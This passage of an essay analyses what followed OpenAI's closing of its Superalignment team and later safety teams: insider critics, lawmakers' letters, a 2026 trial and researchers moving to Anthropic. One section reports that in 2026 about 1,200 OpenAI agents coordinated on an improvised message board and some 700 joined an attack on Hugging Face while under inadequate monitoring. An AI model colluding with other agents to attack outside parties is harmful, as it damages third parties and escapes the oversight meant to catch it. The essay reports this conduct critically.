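This is good evidence about the researchers but weaker evidence about the executives. Leike and Sutskever wrote the 2023 warning, while other people decided who got the chips. The team could have been serious even if the executives who turned down its requests were not. Salib also reads too much into the resignations when he argues that safety researchers would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned their work. Sutskever had another reason to leave, because he had voted to fire Altman and had not worked at the company since. His farewell message predicted success,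 but that is weak evidence because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time penalized criticism.

Closing a team also doesn't always end its work. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff, arguing that safety belongs throughout a company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment had a famous leader and a public promise and still couldn't get enough compute, so a separate team didn't guarantee resources. But its members were unlikely to do better once they were scattered and could no longer cite that promise.

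OpenAI had a large alignment department again by 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its concern about superintelligence was fake from the start. The closing is better evidence that OpenAI favored products over work on superintelligence safety when both needed chips.

### Insiders who became critics

The more hopeful reading is that the closing did some good by sending insiders out to warn the public. Less than three weeks later, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that they wanted more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. In August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past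 several months.

Members of Congress responded mostly to other complaints. Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI* connects the five senators' July letter to two reports, one that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its newest model and one that whistleblowers had complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Senator Grassley's letter also cited the rushed tests, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said it had not cut corners. Warren and Trahan cited a newspaper story about the insiders' warnings. Rushed tests and agreements that silence employees would have been scandals even if OpenAI had never promised to automate alignment.

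Kokotajlo may be the critic with the most lasting influence. The AI Futures Project, where he works, now calls for an industry-wide pause. But he was never on the Superalignment team, and he quit before it closed. According to Obsolete, Aschenbrenner, who was on the team, instead became a prominent advocate of the view that democracies must win a race with China to build superhuman AI. Brundage, another former insider, argued that this attitude encourages companies to cut corners on safety.

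Concern in 2024 did not lead to binding rules in California either. OpenAI formally opposed SB 1047, which Obsolete calls the first major binding AI safety bill in the United States, and the governor vetoed it four months after Superalignment closed.

Former insiders also spoke in court in 2026, when *Musk v. OpenAI* went to trial. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. The risks came up anyway. Asked to explain AGI, Musk said AI could be smarter than any human by the following year. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, said the race to build AGI itself threatened humanity.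 The judge pointed out that Musk was building the same technology despite these risks.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Murati and Helen Toner, a former board member, to attack Altman's credibility. Neither article mentions the closed teams. Sutskever and Toner were on the board that fired Altman six months before Superalignment closed, so their distrust of him began before the closing. The trial shows that former insiders can damage a company's reputation for safety, but it provides little evidence that the closing turned them into critics.

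Speaking out also has a drawback, which Obsolete describes in discussing Brundage's departure. Someone who leaves and complains publicly puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages other careful people from working there. Losing those people matters little if the company's leaders would never have listened to them, but it matters more if the leaders might have been persuaded.

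### What went to Anthropic

Leike moved to Anthropic and continued the same research program. Kirchner went there too, and both worked on Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated weak-to-strong research, which is close to what OpenAI proposed in 2023. So the research survived, and it may have done better at Anthropic than it would have on a team that couldn't get enough chips.

When Leike left OpenAI, he could take his knowledge with him, but the 20% of compute, the 2027 date and the commitment to convince outside scientists were the company's promises and did not move with him. They were the parts of the 2023 plan that outsiders could check.

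John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work there, left for Anthropic in August 2024. About six months later he joined a start-up founded by Murati, where OpenAI's former safety lead, Lilian Weng, also went, according to Obsolete. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, and OpenAI also hired its last head of Preparedness from Anthropic. Safety researchers who left one company often joined another, so the number of departures from OpenAI is a poor measure of how much safety research the field was doing.

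Leike's public message also changed between May 2024, when he said OpenAI neglected safety, and early 2026, when he wrote from Anthropic that alignment increasingly looked solvable. He may be right, but the change makes it harder to argue that the closing was useful because it alarmed people, since they had less reason for alarm to the extent that the work survived.

### Do repeated closings stop causing alarm?

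The later closings seem to have attracted less attention. In August 2026 The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. It left out Mission Alignment, which had closed only six months earlier.

People may have grown used to news of safety teams closing, but the cases also differed. Mission Alignment had seven employees, and its leader accepted a new title instead of resigning in protest. AGI Readiness closed five months after Superalignment, when the subject was still fresh, but Brundage left on good terms and did not accuse anyone of choosing products over safety.

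The Hugging Face break-in alarmed officials in the summer of 2026. Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman about it on August 3. A month later Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. He asked how OpenAI had classified the models' risks under its Preparedness Framework and who had made the classification. He did not mention the reported breakup of the Preparedness team, whose job had been to assess such risks.

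The firings in October got a much stronger response. Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight. Constantin reports that their letter also cited a New York Times account that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that slower testing would put the release dates at risk. Leike had made a similar complaint in 2024, but now lawmakers could connect the problem to an attack on another company.

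In both years, people reacted most strongly when named insiders accused OpenAI of something specific. That fits these few cases better than the idea that the public had stopped caring, though the break-in would have made almost any bad news about safety at OpenAI more alarming in 2026.

Repeated departures could still reduce alarm by leaving fewer people inside who are willing to speak. Korbak et al. write that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A firing can therefore cause an outcry now and make the next problem harder to discover.

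### Alarm at a broken promise

OpenAI's 2023 announcement of Superalignment helped make the later alarm possible. After OpenAI abandoned the plan, Kahn and Salib both judged the company by what it had promised. Without the announcement, the resignations would still have been news, but the reassignment of 25 researchers might have looked like an ordinary reorganization.

Whether this counts in the plan's favor depends on what people conclude from the closing. The earlier formula for urgency, *U* = *p* × *s*, multiplies belief in the danger by how much effort now would help. Take the same imaginary person whom the announcement both worried and reassured:

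| Stage | *p* | *s* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| After it, with strong reassurance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| After the closing, still believing the warning | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After the closing, dismissing the warning as marketing | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

If the person still believes the warning, the closing removes the reassurance and urgency rises to 0.10, twice its original level. But if OpenAI had published the same warning without a plan, and the person had believed it, urgency would have reached 0.10 in July 2023. The plan and the closing would then have only delayed the rise by ten months. They added to urgency only if the person believed the warning because OpenAI promised a team and compute. If the person decides that the warning was only marketing, urgency ends at half its original level.

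Even in the best case, this is a weak defense of making such promises, because the benefit comes from breaking them. A worse failure would count as a greater benefit, and no company could honestly give this as its reason for announcing a plan. The defense would also make the plans impossible to criticize, because both solving alignment and frightening people by failing would count in their favor. The researchers who believed OpenAI's promise also spent months asking for compute they could have used to study the problem.
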